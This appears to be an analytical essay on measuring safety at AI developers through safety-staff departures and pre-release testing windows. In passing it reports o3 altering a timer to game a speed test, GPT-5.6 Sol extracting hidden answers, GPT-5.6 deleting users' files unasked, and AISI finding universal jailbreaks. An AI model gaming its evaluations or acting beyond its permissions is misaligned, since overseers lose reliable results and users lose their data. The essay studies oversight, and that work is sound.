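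For each person who leaves, the observer records a reason and a destination. The reason may have little to do with testing. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind over a military contract, as he explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). The destination matters because a person may continue the same work elsewhere. Dylan Scandinaro left safety research at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, according to VKTR's *A world in peril*.

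When a developer and its departing staff disagree about the reason for a departure, the observer should record both versions. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, citing a "breach of trust", but the researchers said the company had put its corporate interests before safety (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Last, the observer compares the result with turnover in the rest of the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its second-in-command, its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer within about a month, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Its heads of safety systems and ethics left around the same time. One of Axios's sources described the exits as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. An observer who tracked only safety staff would have seen a safety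 exodus and missed the departures on the commercial side.

### From 30 to 16 at OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. That August he told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten who had left, including Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

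If each of the 30 people had a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, a round figure chosen for illustration, and decided independently, the expected number of exits would be 6, not 14. The chance of exactly *k* exits would be C(30, *k*) × 0.2<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.8<sup>30−*k*</sup>, where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* leavers from 30. Adding this up for every *k* from 14 to 30 gives the chance of at least 14 exits, which is 0.0009, or about one in a thousand. Kokotajlo placed the departures in 2024, so they took about eight months rather than a year, which makes ordinary turnover an even poorer explanation.

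But one in a thousand is too low, mainly because colleagues don't decide independently. One major departure can set off others, a pattern that Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* describes among AI researchers in general. At OpenAI, the two heads of Superalignment left in May, the company dissolved the team, and other exits followed. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each person has a 20% chance of leaving, but in the tenth a leader leaves and the chance rises to 50%. Then 14 or more exits happen in about 7% of years, about 80 times as often as in the first calculation.

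The result also depends heavily on the 20% annual departure rate. At 30%, which would not be unusual for people whom many rivals want to hire, the chance of 14 or more exits is about 4% even if everyone decides independently.

The count is also one person's estimate. Kokotajlo knew the staff well, but he had been gone for four months when he gave the figures, and he said "about" 30 and "about" 16. If only the ten people Goldman names had left, the chance of at least ten of 30 people leaving at 20% turnover would be 6%. Kokotajlo also said that some who remained had moved to other teams, where OpenAI let them work on similar projects. It isn't clear whether he included them in the 16.

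The company may have hired new people, which makes the figure harder to interpret. If 16 is the number who remained of the original 30, the team may have been larger than 16. If 16 was everyone then working on AGI safety, any hires would mean that more than 14 people had left.

People discuss this case because it was extreme. Watching five developers for four years each gives 20 chances to see a one-in-a-thousand year, and the probability of seeing at least one is about 2%.

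The exits still look like more than ordinary turnover, particularly because Leike said publicly that safety had lost out to products. But 14 exits that follow from one quarrel are closer to one piece of evidence than to 14. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" without coordination, and said he could not speak for all of their reasons.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

The table dates each event by its first public report. The grade applies to the reason for the event, because nobody disputes that the events happened. An on-record statement by a company counts as grade 2.

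| Date | Event | Reason given | Company's account | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Candela gives up the post of head of preparedness at OpenAI | Return to hands-on work | He is working on other areas that excite him | Obsolete | 3 |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team | Its leader says the research was "wrapping up" | Members have other roles | Tech Brew | 3 |
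| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | Pressure to set aside what matters most; crises beyond AI | None quoted | Tech Brew | 3 |
| Feb 2026 | Hitzig leaves OpenAI | Advertising | It will label adverts, which won't affect answers | Tech Brew | 3 |
| Feb 2026 | Scandinaro leaves Anthropic for OpenAI | Much safety work to do, and little time | None quoted | VKTR | 3 |
| July 2026 | Heidecke leaves OpenAI as safety merges with research | None quoted | Safety work will have an earlier, more direct role | Zeff | 2 |
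| July 2026 | Turner explains his exit from Google DeepMind | Military contract | Managers had told him Google would not sign | Turner | 3 |
| Sept 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | Developers are racing and not acting responsibly | No immediate response | Huamani | 3 |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | They say they put safety first | Breach of rules on sensitive information | Chan | 2 and 3, in conflict |
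| Oct 2026 | Robinson leaves OpenAI | Too little care between launches | It keeps strengthening its practices | The News International | 3 |

Almost every reason is grade 3, so the grades barely distinguish the cases. It helps more to ask what each person was in a position to see. Robinson's evidence bears most directly on testing, because he wrote the safety reports for launches. After three and a half years at OpenAI, he said in an Atlantic essay that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He said new rules would not be enough, and told the broadcaster NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

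Coxon had a different advantage, since he had worked at both companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, whereas Anthropic's staff understood them but raced anyway, believing that no rival would be as responsible. His account is good first-hand evidence of production pressure but weaker evidence about safety work, which wasn't his job.

Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research, so he would have known if the company was weakening its tests. But his farewell, which The Decoder quotes, was vague. He wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and said he had seen this in himself and in society. He named no test that Anthropic had dropped. An observer who codes this as an exit over safety is assuming much that he didn't say.

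Press coverage of OpenAI in 2026 allows a rough tally. Between January and early October, at least nine people in safety, ethics or mission-alignment posts left. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive. The departures also included Heidecke, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Zeff and Axios quote none of these last four on why they left. Only Robinson resigned and publicly blamed the company's handling of safety. The headlines "Nine safety and ethics staff leave OpenAI" and "One resigns over safety" would both be accurate, but neither gives a departure rate without the total number of such staff.

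### Advertising, military work and leaks

Hitzig objected that advertising gives OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules, and that users have told ChatGPT things they would never tell a search engine or a shop. An observer could count this objection, which also concerns privacy, as a sign of commercial pressure, but it provides no information about whether OpenAI tests its models properly.

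Turner's case is harder to classify. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts for "all lawful use", and he tried to stop Google from agreeing. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight mechanisms, which Google DeepMind's chief executive passed to policy staff. Google then signed a contract that, by Turner's account, did not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that about 600 Google employees had opposed the deal.

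A count of exits over testing should leave Turner out, because none of this is about testing. But his account bears on whether a developer keeps a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive. A developer's safety framework is largely made of such commitments, so it makes sense to give exits like his their own code.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026. He had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. Turner welcomed his exit but noted that no public information tied it to the military contract. An observer should record the departure as "reason unknown" rather than assume that Dean left over the contract.

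The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At first the public had mainly the company's side. On 2 October Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive material. At that point, an observer would have coded the case as a leak. A week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak added that the company had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI replied, without giving specifics, that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

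Outsiders can't settle whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals reveal little about its safety work. If the researchers are right, the company punished safety staff for being open with an outside evaluator, which is more worrying than a resignation. Either way, the dismissals may affect later readings of the indicator. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers feared a "chilling" effect on colleagues. If staff do become more cautious, fewer public complaints from OpenAI will not be evidence that safety has improved.

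Beiermeister's dismissal is also hard to interpret. According to Tech Brew, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had earlier opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The order of events suggests a connection, but only weakly, because safety executives raise objections so often that almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection.

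### Disbanded teams

When OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, it transferred all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed that they had new roles, as Ropek (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. This event would add zero to a count of departures and one to a count of disbanded teams, and it makes no sense to add the two counts together. A transferred employee who checked models for dangerous behaviour may still do the same work under a different manager.

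Six months or a year after a team disappears, an observer can look up each former member and note whether that person still works on safety, works on something else or has left. Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became chief futurist in February and told colleagues in July that he was leaving, after nine years of safety research. So at least one of the seven had gone within about five months.

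Losing a separate safety team may change more than headcount, because such a team has a leader whose job is to object, and colleagues know whom to call. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in under two years that the company had made safety staff report to a head of research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct say in launch decisions. That could well be true, since a tester who learns of a model a week before its release can't do much. The drawback is that the executive responsible for warning against a release is now also responsible for research.

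In a memo to staff that Zeff saw, Chen wrote that demands on safety are growing because OpenAI trains models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". This could be an honest reason to reorganize, but the company is also admitting that the pressure has increased. Gizmodo offered the generous reading, that a young industry is still learning where safety checks belong, and noted that there was no direct evidence for a worse one.

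Gizmodo also joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is pretty much always leaving. Its timeline from May 2024 to July 2026 includes five exits by people who led some part of OpenAI's safety work: Leike, Miles Brundage, Andrea Vallone, Achiam and Heidecke. Adding Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, makes six in 26 months. Heidecke held the post for about two years. If there are four such posts at any time and people keep them for two years on average, we would expect about 4.3 exits in 26 months, and six or more would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Under those assumptions, six exits is not unusual, even though starting the window at Leike's exit inflates the count.

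On those assumptions, another head of safety leaving should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. But two years is a short time to build a test programme and find its weak points, so the short tenure may itself be a problem, even if it is normal for the industry.

### Moves to a rival's safety team

Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, the post Candela had given up the year before. This move should count as a loss for Anthropic and a gain for OpenAI, so it cancels out in a total for all developers. But Sharma, who planned to study poetry, counts as a loss in that total.

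At least some of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 went to a rival that also works on safety. John Schulman, one of the ten people Goldman names, went to Anthropic but didn't stay long. A later list of researcher moves shows him leaving in January 2025.

When safety staff move between developers, overall risk can rise or fall depending on which developer needs them more. If they move from the least careful company to the most careful, the industry's total safety staff stays the same, but the danger grows at the company they left. An observer should therefore track arrivals and departures separately for each developer, and use the industry total to check whether people are leaving the field altogether.

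### Where the names come from

Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn reveal quiet moves like Candela's. But people write their own profiles, update them late and seldom explain why they left. A count based on profiles will also miss anyone who never had one or who describes safety work as "research".

Author lists on papers and system cards give a rough idea of who works on what, which helps in estimating the denominator. They lag behind staffing changes because a paper can come out months after one of its authors has left. They also depend on what the company allows people to publish, so tighter restrictions could shrink them even if nobody left. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on research about AGI risk, and said its communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what could be published.

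Farewell posts are the best source on why researchers leave, but also the most selective. Those who write them tend to have strong views, while a researcher who leaves for better pay has little reason to write a long post about it. The press then chooses which posts to cover. Coverage also differs between companies. Nolan observes that departing staff had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI and had largely spared Anthropic until Coxon. That may reflect how the two companies behave, or what reporters look for.

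Non-disparagement clauses can also keep people quiet. In these clauses, departing employees promise not to criticize the company, sometimes in exchange for severance pay. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, relates an allegation that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and retreated only after OpenAI was publicly criticized for a similar practice. The post cites former employees, but a hostile summary of their accounts is weaker evidence than the agreements would be. If such clauses are common, the public record understates the number of complaints, most of all at the companies with the strictest terms.

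An observer with two independent lists of leavers can estimate how many leavers appear on neither. Suppose profiles reveal 12 exits, the press reports 8, and 6 people appear on both lists. The press found half the people on the profile list (6 of 12), so it probably found about half of all leavers, which puts the total at about 16. The two lists together contain 14 names, so about 2 are missing. In practice the lists are not independent, because well-known people are more likely to appear on both. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

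### Two automated counts

Keenable, an automated research service, published two counts of almost the same thing that differ widely. *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) found 21 moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to 24 August 2026. *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) found 51 from January 2025 to 27 August 2026, a difference that the three extra days can't explain.

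The longer list covers named researchers, research engineers, research leaders and technical founders. The shorter one counts any reported direct move between companies it classes as frontier developers, and is based on five rounds of searching. The gap probably comes from both the definitions and the thoroughness of the searches, but a reader can't tell how much each contributes. For moves from OpenAI to Meta, the shorter list has 7 and the longer 13.

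The lists also suggest different conclusions about whether OpenAI was losing talent. In the shorter one, OpenAI lost seven researchers and gained eight. In the longer one, more people left OpenAI than any other developer, and half of all moves were to Meta.

Neither list is much use for counting safety exits, because both cover only moves from one frontier developer to another. They leave out people like Sharma, who left for poetry, and they mix safety staff with everyone else. They do include people who join, which the press tends to miss. According to the shorter list, Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI in July 2026, the same month her successor as head of safety systems left. If that is correct and she went back to safety work, OpenAI's loss that month was smaller than it appeared from the headlines. But the list does not give her new job, and it comes from an automated search of secondary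 pages, which is grade 5 evidence.

### What those who stay say

Worried employees do not always leave. Nolan reports that after Coxon resigned, two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

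In February 2026, Axios judged in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) that most people at these companies were still confident they could steer the technology safely. In August, one source told Axios of "a lot of real concern internally" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In November, more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

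These reports seem to show that opinion inside the companies grew more pessimistic over the year, but none of them surveyed the staff. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the people at two companies with thousands of employees, and those who are worried have more reason to call a reporter. The evidence is grade 4, and much of it concerns whether anyone can control such models rather than whether managers cut the tests. The part that bears directly on production pressure is the fear employees expressed to Mills that executives will choose profits over safety.

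OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Normalized deviance can't explain why Hubinger and Marks stay, since they still notice the problem. They may believe they can do more from inside. Some of their colleagues may also have a financial reason to wait, since both companies are selling shares to the public or preparing to. So a year with few resignations may also mean that staff are alarmed but staying anyway.

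## Measuring how long models are tested before release

Testing time can be easier to observe than staff concerns, which may stay private. A developer has to announce a release, and outside testers sometimes publish the date they first received the model. The time between these dates is easy to calculate, but a single release can have several testing windows.

The independent evaluator METR published a diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. METR received an early checkpoint, a version saved during development, on 4 November and a second on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

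The window was therefore 15 days counted from METR's first access, 12 from the arrival of the final version, or 7 from the bug warning. METR collected its published results on the final model after the warning, so it either repeated the tests in the two days before it sent the draft or filled in some results later. METR's description of the whole evaluation as taking two weeks is fair, but a reader could easily take it to mean two weeks with the finished model.

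### Which days to count

The testing window for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 12 days, counting from the near-final version. Few evaluators publish enough detail to calculate this, and many disclose only the date they first received any version. Counting from that date is a cruder measure, because a developer can lengthen the window by sharing an early checkpoint sooner while giving testers less time with the model that the public will use.

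Testing time also depends on who is testing. A developer's own staff can test a model throughout its training, whereas outsiders usually get access near the end. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that the company tested o3 during training and on intermediate versions, then ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it might launch. Staff could have had months with a model that outsiders had for two weeks. If a developer moved work from outside testers to its own staff, outsiders would have less testing time and staff might have more, but the public would probably hear only about the reduction for outsiders.

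Counting calendar days also leaves out how many people were testing. Suppose a developer gives four testers 30 days with one model and fifteen testers 10 days with the next. The testing period falls by two-thirds, but the number of tester-days rises from 120 to 150. The larger group may find more faults because fifteen people can try fifteen kinds of attack at once, but they can't finish a three-week experiment in 10 days.

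An evaluator's staff time, rather than the release date, may sometimes limit how long a model is tested. When METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation, the skilled work of drawing out a model's full abilities. That was less than it had spent on some earlier models. The companies had already released these models and weren't involved in the testing, so a launch deadline can't explain the short effort. The limit was more probably METR's own staff time. If a developer doubled its testing window, a short-staffed evaluator might add few tester-days.

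### What OpenAI's testers said in April 2025

The best-known claim about testing windows is still the Financial Times report of 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time from six months to days. The newspaper's sources also made more specific complaints, some of which outsiders can check more easily than how long testing lasted.

According to Windows Central, one person who had worked on GPT-4 testing or knew it well said that testers had found dangerous capabilities two months in. A person familiar with o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The rush to test models may have started before 2025. According to an earlier anonymous account, OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party in 2024 before its safety team had run the tests.

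A former technical employee said OpenAI was testing checkpoints and then releasing a later version, and called this bad practice, according to The Decoder. Another complaint concerned OpenAI's commitment to fine-tune models (train them further on chosen material) to find out, for example, how much they could help somebody misuse biology. This takes custom data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models.

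OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required the fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

OpenAI released o3 five days after the story, and its system card partly supports both sides. Outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates, but METR's results came from the early ones. OpenAI's final round of tests on the launch candidates was automated. The former employee therefore seems to have been right about the practice. Whether it did any harm depends on how much the versions differed, which OpenAI could show by running the same tests on both. OpenAI had also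 fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of o3 to answer any request, however harmful, but removing a model's refusals is different from teaching it more biology.

The card also complicates the claim that testers had only days. Windows Central wrote that o3's testers would have less than a week, apparently basing this on rumours of an imminent release. According to OpenAI, METR's work spanned 15 days, so it must have started by about 2 April, more than a week before the story appeared. Fifteen days is still a twelfth of six months, and other testers may well have had less time.

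In those 15 days, METR still caught o3 tampering with the scoring in one experiment. Asked to make a piece of software run faster, the model did this in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by altering the timer. METR did not conclude that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. In OpenAI's summary of the work, METR warned that testing a model only after its training has finished allows limited assurances about safety. Adding more days of testing at the end would not solve that problem.

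### Seven releases from 2023 to 2026

The table covers seven OpenAI models. Each testing window starts when an outside tester first gets access to any version of the model. METR tested every model except GPT-5.5, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested. The grade applies to the length of the window.

| Model | Version tested | First access | Release | Days between | Grade |
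|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Early | | 14 March 2023 | | |
| GPT-4.5 | Early | About 20 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | About 7 | 3 |
| o3 | Early | | 16 April 2025 | About 15 or more | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Early | About 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | About 28 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Early, then final | 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 15 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Safeguards not final | | April 2026 | | |
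| GPT-5.6 Sol | Final | | 26 June 2026 (limited), 9 July 2026 (public) | | |

Ten cells are blank. Two first-access dates come from counting back, using the facts that METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release and had GPT-5 for four weeks. The figure for o3 assumes that METR had finished its 15 days of work when OpenAI published the system card. The table omits the six months reported for GPT-4 because that figure comes from the press and may include testing by OpenAI's own staff, so it may not measure the same thing as the other rows.

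The four known windows show no steady decline. The shortest, for GPT-4.5, came before the Financial Times story, and the longest came four months after it. If outsiders had six months with GPT-4, the large fall happened between 2023 and early 2025, and the windows then varied between one and four weeks. The four figures come from one evaluator and one developer, so they can't support much more than that, and they don't show whether Google or Anthropic gave testers longer.

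For 2026 the observer can't calculate a testing window, because METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of the summer, does not give the date METR's access began. In some ways, though, the access was better. METR had the final version, another version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model. A tester with this access could learn more in a week than one with only an early checkpoint could learn in a month.

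Confidentiality may explain some missing dates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with assessors, which require them to submit publications for its written approval and make the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor that felt rushed might therefore need permission to reveal how long it had. METR reports that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. Still, the developer's lawyers have reviewed any date in such a report, so it is a little less independent than grade 3 suggests.

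METR has published no report on some models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's model evaluations, with none between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in that period. METR may have had no access to those models, or it may have tested them without publishing the results. It may also have chosen to do other work, since it lists two broader risk assessment exercises in 2026 and now recommends studying developers' internal incidents and their ability to catch a misbehaving model. Someone who counted only pre-release reports would mistake that change of method for a loss of scrutiny.

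### What extra time can reveal

The simplest argument for a long testing window comes from GPT-4. If testers needed two months to find its dangerous capabilities, testers with 15 days would have missed them unless they could work about four times as fast. But the account of the two months is anonymous, and nobody has said publicly what the capabilities were or why finding them took that long. Testers in 2023 were also still inventing their methods.

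More recent cases suggest that skilled people can find some serious faults quickly. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A universal jailbreak is a single method of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, in this case requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

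In this case, testers lacked time or access at the end of testing, after OpenAI had changed its safeguards. A three-month testing window would have the same weakness if the developer made its last change the day before release. The time between the last significant change and release is therefore also worth recording, along with whether the people who found a fault had a chance to test again.

Testers also need time to work out what their results mean. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if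 it counted them as successes.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Even with the tests finished, a developer in a hurry could have published whichever figure it liked best. With more time, METR could have repaired the tasks or written new ones, which is slow work that requires experts.

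Computers can run most of the tests for rare behaviour, but people may have to read the results. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 runs. If each run takes an hour and a thousand can run at once, the computers finish in about 30 hours.

An automated monitor then has to pick out the suspicious runs. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs (7%) as possible cheating, and staff who read them concluded that 14 were real. At that rate, people would have to read 2,100 of 30,000 runs. At ten minutes each, this would take one reviewer about 44 working days, or ten reviewers between four and five. The developer could shorten this with a better monitor or by reading only a sample, but a sample would probably miss the one or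 two dangerous runs that the testing was meant to find.

Models that work alone for long periods are also harder to test. In July 2026 OpenAI described one such model that, in limited internal use, took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not caught. Tests built for shorter tasks may miss such behaviour no matter how often staff repeat them. If a model goes wrong only on the third day of a run, testers need three days to see the failure, even if they run a thousand copies in parallel.

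### Why a shorter window may be harmless

OpenAI's efficiency defence was hard to assess in April 2025, but the company has since published more about its automated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguard testing "more intensive than for any earlier release", including more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks. That is about 2,100 A100 graphics chips running continuously for two weeks. No plausible number of people could try as many prompts in that time, although the number of hours does not measure how good the attacks were. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours during pre-release testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77*.

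Another OpenAI method estimates, before a model's release, how it will behave in public use. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the new replies. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. To check the method, OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.5 and compared the estimates with the model's behavior in real use. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

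This is good evidence that automation can replace some slow testing. A few people typing prompts for six months would have struggled to estimate a rate as low as 8.6 in 100,000. But the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories, and the simulation uses ordinary text conversations, so it is a poor substitute for an expert trying to make the model design a weapon.

Many releases are small updates, which may not need a full examination each time. METR had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to produce AI that greatly speeds up AI research or can survive and copy itself without human help. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it mainly had to check that the improvement was modest. It found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It seems reasonable that METR had about two weeks to test this model, after having four for GPT-5.

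But small updates can add up. The time horizon grew by 18% between those two models, and four such steps would nearly double it. METR accounted for this by projecting growth forward, with an upper end of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 11 hours on METR's usual scoring, which counts cheating as failure. The projection therefore held up fairly well on that scoring, though the uncertainty was wide and METR had revised its set of tasks. A developer that shortens testing for updates without making such a projection has less justification for doing so.

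Finally, testing continues after release. OpenAI runs automated attacks on GPT-5.6 continuously, and when somebody reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, changes the safeguards and tests again. This makes sense for a model on the company's own servers, which it can change quickly. It can't undo harm that has already happened, and it wouldn't work for a model whose files anyone can download.

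### Telling efficiency from haste

To tell the two apart, an observer has to look at what else changed when the testing window did. The most accessible evidence is the list of tests in successive system cards. If a test of biological misuse appears in one card and is missing from the next, the developer may have run out of time, or it may have dropped the test because models all scored nearly full marks. OpenAI gave the latter reason for replacing its older tests of forbidden content with harder ones based on real conversations. If no harder test replaces the old one and the developer doesn't explain why, haste becomes more likely.

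Tester-days would be a more useful measure than calendar days, but developers and evaluators seldom publish them. METR's remark about one workday per model is a rare exception, and it covers only one part of the work. Evaluators could state how many people worked on a model, for how many days each, and which planned tests they did not finish, without revealing a developer's secrets. Until they publish these details, claims that automation has made up for shorter testing periods rest mostly on the developer's own account (grade 2).

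Faults that appear after release seem to be the most direct check on whether testing was long enough, but those that testers missed need to be separated from those they had already found. Users of GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted files without permission, according to the Center for AI Safety. An OpenAI employee answered that such incidents were very rare and resulted from unsafe configurations. OpenAI had already reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users asked for in coding tasks, though still at a low rate. The testers had found the tendency and the company released the model anyway, so the incidents should not be counted as a fault that hurried testers missed. Another month of testing might have measured the tendency more precisely without changing the decision to release.

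The unwanted behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model is different because the existing tests were unsuited to finding it. Only a third kind of fault, one that the planned tests would have caught if anyone had finished them, is evidence that the testing window was too short. An observer comparing releases should count only faults of this third kind and allow for the number of users, since a model with ten times the users will produce more reports even if it is no worse. However, outsiders rarely know which planned tests went unfinished. Faults also take months to emerge, by which time the developer may have released two more models.

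If a developer halves its testing window but keeps every test, uses at least as many tester-days, and has no more serious faults per million users than before, greater efficiency is the better explanation. Haste is the better explanation if the final version received only automated tests while people examined an earlier version, or if the developer released a fix before the person who found the fault could try to exploit it again. By this standard, o3 and GPT-5.5 each show one sign of haste. That is some reason for concern about those two releases, but too little to show that OpenAI was cutting corners throughout.

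### Governments and the length of the window

Rules, as well as competition, influence testing time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers who sign it can comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires them to have independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. A developer is exempt if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator.

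The first exemption turns the argument about small updates into a rule. A developer could give outsiders no time to test a qualifying model without breaching the Code, so an observer should record the exemption rather than a window of zero days. Similarity depends partly on performance in standard tests, but a model can score much like its predecessor and still behave differently when it works alone. The second exemption may matter more than it appears to, because few organisations can do outside testing and several developers may want them in the same month.

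In the United States, the government directly delayed releases in 2026. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the government requested this limited release. According to the Center for AI Safety, it was meant to let officials assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Anthropic had earlier received a directive to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities.

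These 13 days lengthened the window to public release but not the window to first release, so an observer should record both. The government had asked for the delay, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had become more patient. The delay may still have been useful, because the limited release gave OpenAI longer to deal with the jailbreaks AISI had found. OpenAI says it did so before the public release.

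The government may take a larger role in model releases. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work in the summer of 2026 on a more systematic way to approve models. According to the article, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency would likely have a crucial role. If every developer has to wait two weeks for officials, that wait won't reflect any one developer's attitude to safety, so observers would need to subtract it and look at the time each company chose to allow.

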